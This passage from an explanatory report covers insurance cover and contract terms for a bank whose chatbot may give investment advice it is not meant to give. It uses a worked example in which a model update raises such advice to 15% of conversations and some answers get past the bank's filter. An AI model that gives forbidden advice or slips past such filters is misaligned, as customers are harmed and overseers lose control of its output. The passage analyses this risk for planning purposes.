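The standard exclusions apply to general liability policies, which would rarely cover a loss from bad investment advice anyway. The exclusions matter more to a company whose chatbot might defame somebody or give medical advice that injures a patient. The bank would normally rely on professional liability insurance, which covers mistakes in professional services. Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that AI exclusions are now spreading to those policies too. British insurers may be more willing to cover AI. Law360's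 *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some are adding wording that expressly covers it.

The standard exclusions cover harm "arising out of" generative AI, and Lyons expects disputes over how broadly they apply. Suppose a human adviser recommends an unsuitable fund after reading a summary that a language model wrote. If the bank's professional policy had the same wording, the insurer could argue that the loss arose out of AI, and the bank could argue that the adviser's judgement caused it. The bank should agree with the insurer on how the policy treats such cases before buying it.

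### Dividing the cost with the developer

The bank and the developer can agree in their contract who pays for an escape. A sensible division would make each party pay for failures in the parts it controls, so the developer would pay for those caused by changes to the model, and the bank for those caused by its instructions, filter or cut-off.

Suppose the developer updates the model without notice, and the model then gives advice in 15% of the conversations that invite it, up from 5%. If the filter still catches 95% of these answers, 150 will get past it each month instead of 50, and the extra 100 will cost customers about £85,000. If the contract limits the developer's liability to a year's fees of £200,000, the extra losses alone would reach that limit in less than three months.

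The bank would also have to prove that the update caused the losses. It could run the same conversations through both versions, but only if it had kept the conversations and the developer still offered the old version. The contract should therefore require notice of changes and continued access to earlier versions. AIUC's filing also recommends recording audit rights and arrangements for leaving a supplier.

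Other clauses may offer less protection than they appear to. Some developers promise to pay if their model's output infringes copyright, but the bank should not assume that this promise covers bad advice. A clause requiring the developer to carry liability insurance gives little protection if the policy excludes AI. The insurance broker Gallagher, in *What construction companies should know*, advises builders to check their contracts for outdated assumptions about cover, and the bank should do the same.

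No contract with the developer can remove the bank's duties to its customers or its regulator. A customer can still claim against the bank, which then has to recover the money from the developer. According to Kvist, American law on nuclear power is similar. The operator of a plant is liable even if a supplier caused the accident, and must carry insurance. The government covers losses above about $15 billion, but no government has promised to cover the bank's largest losses.

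The FCA also forbids the firms it regulates from insuring themselves against its fines. Insurance pays only for claims customers make, so customers who never claim bear their losses unless the bank finds them in its records and compensates them.
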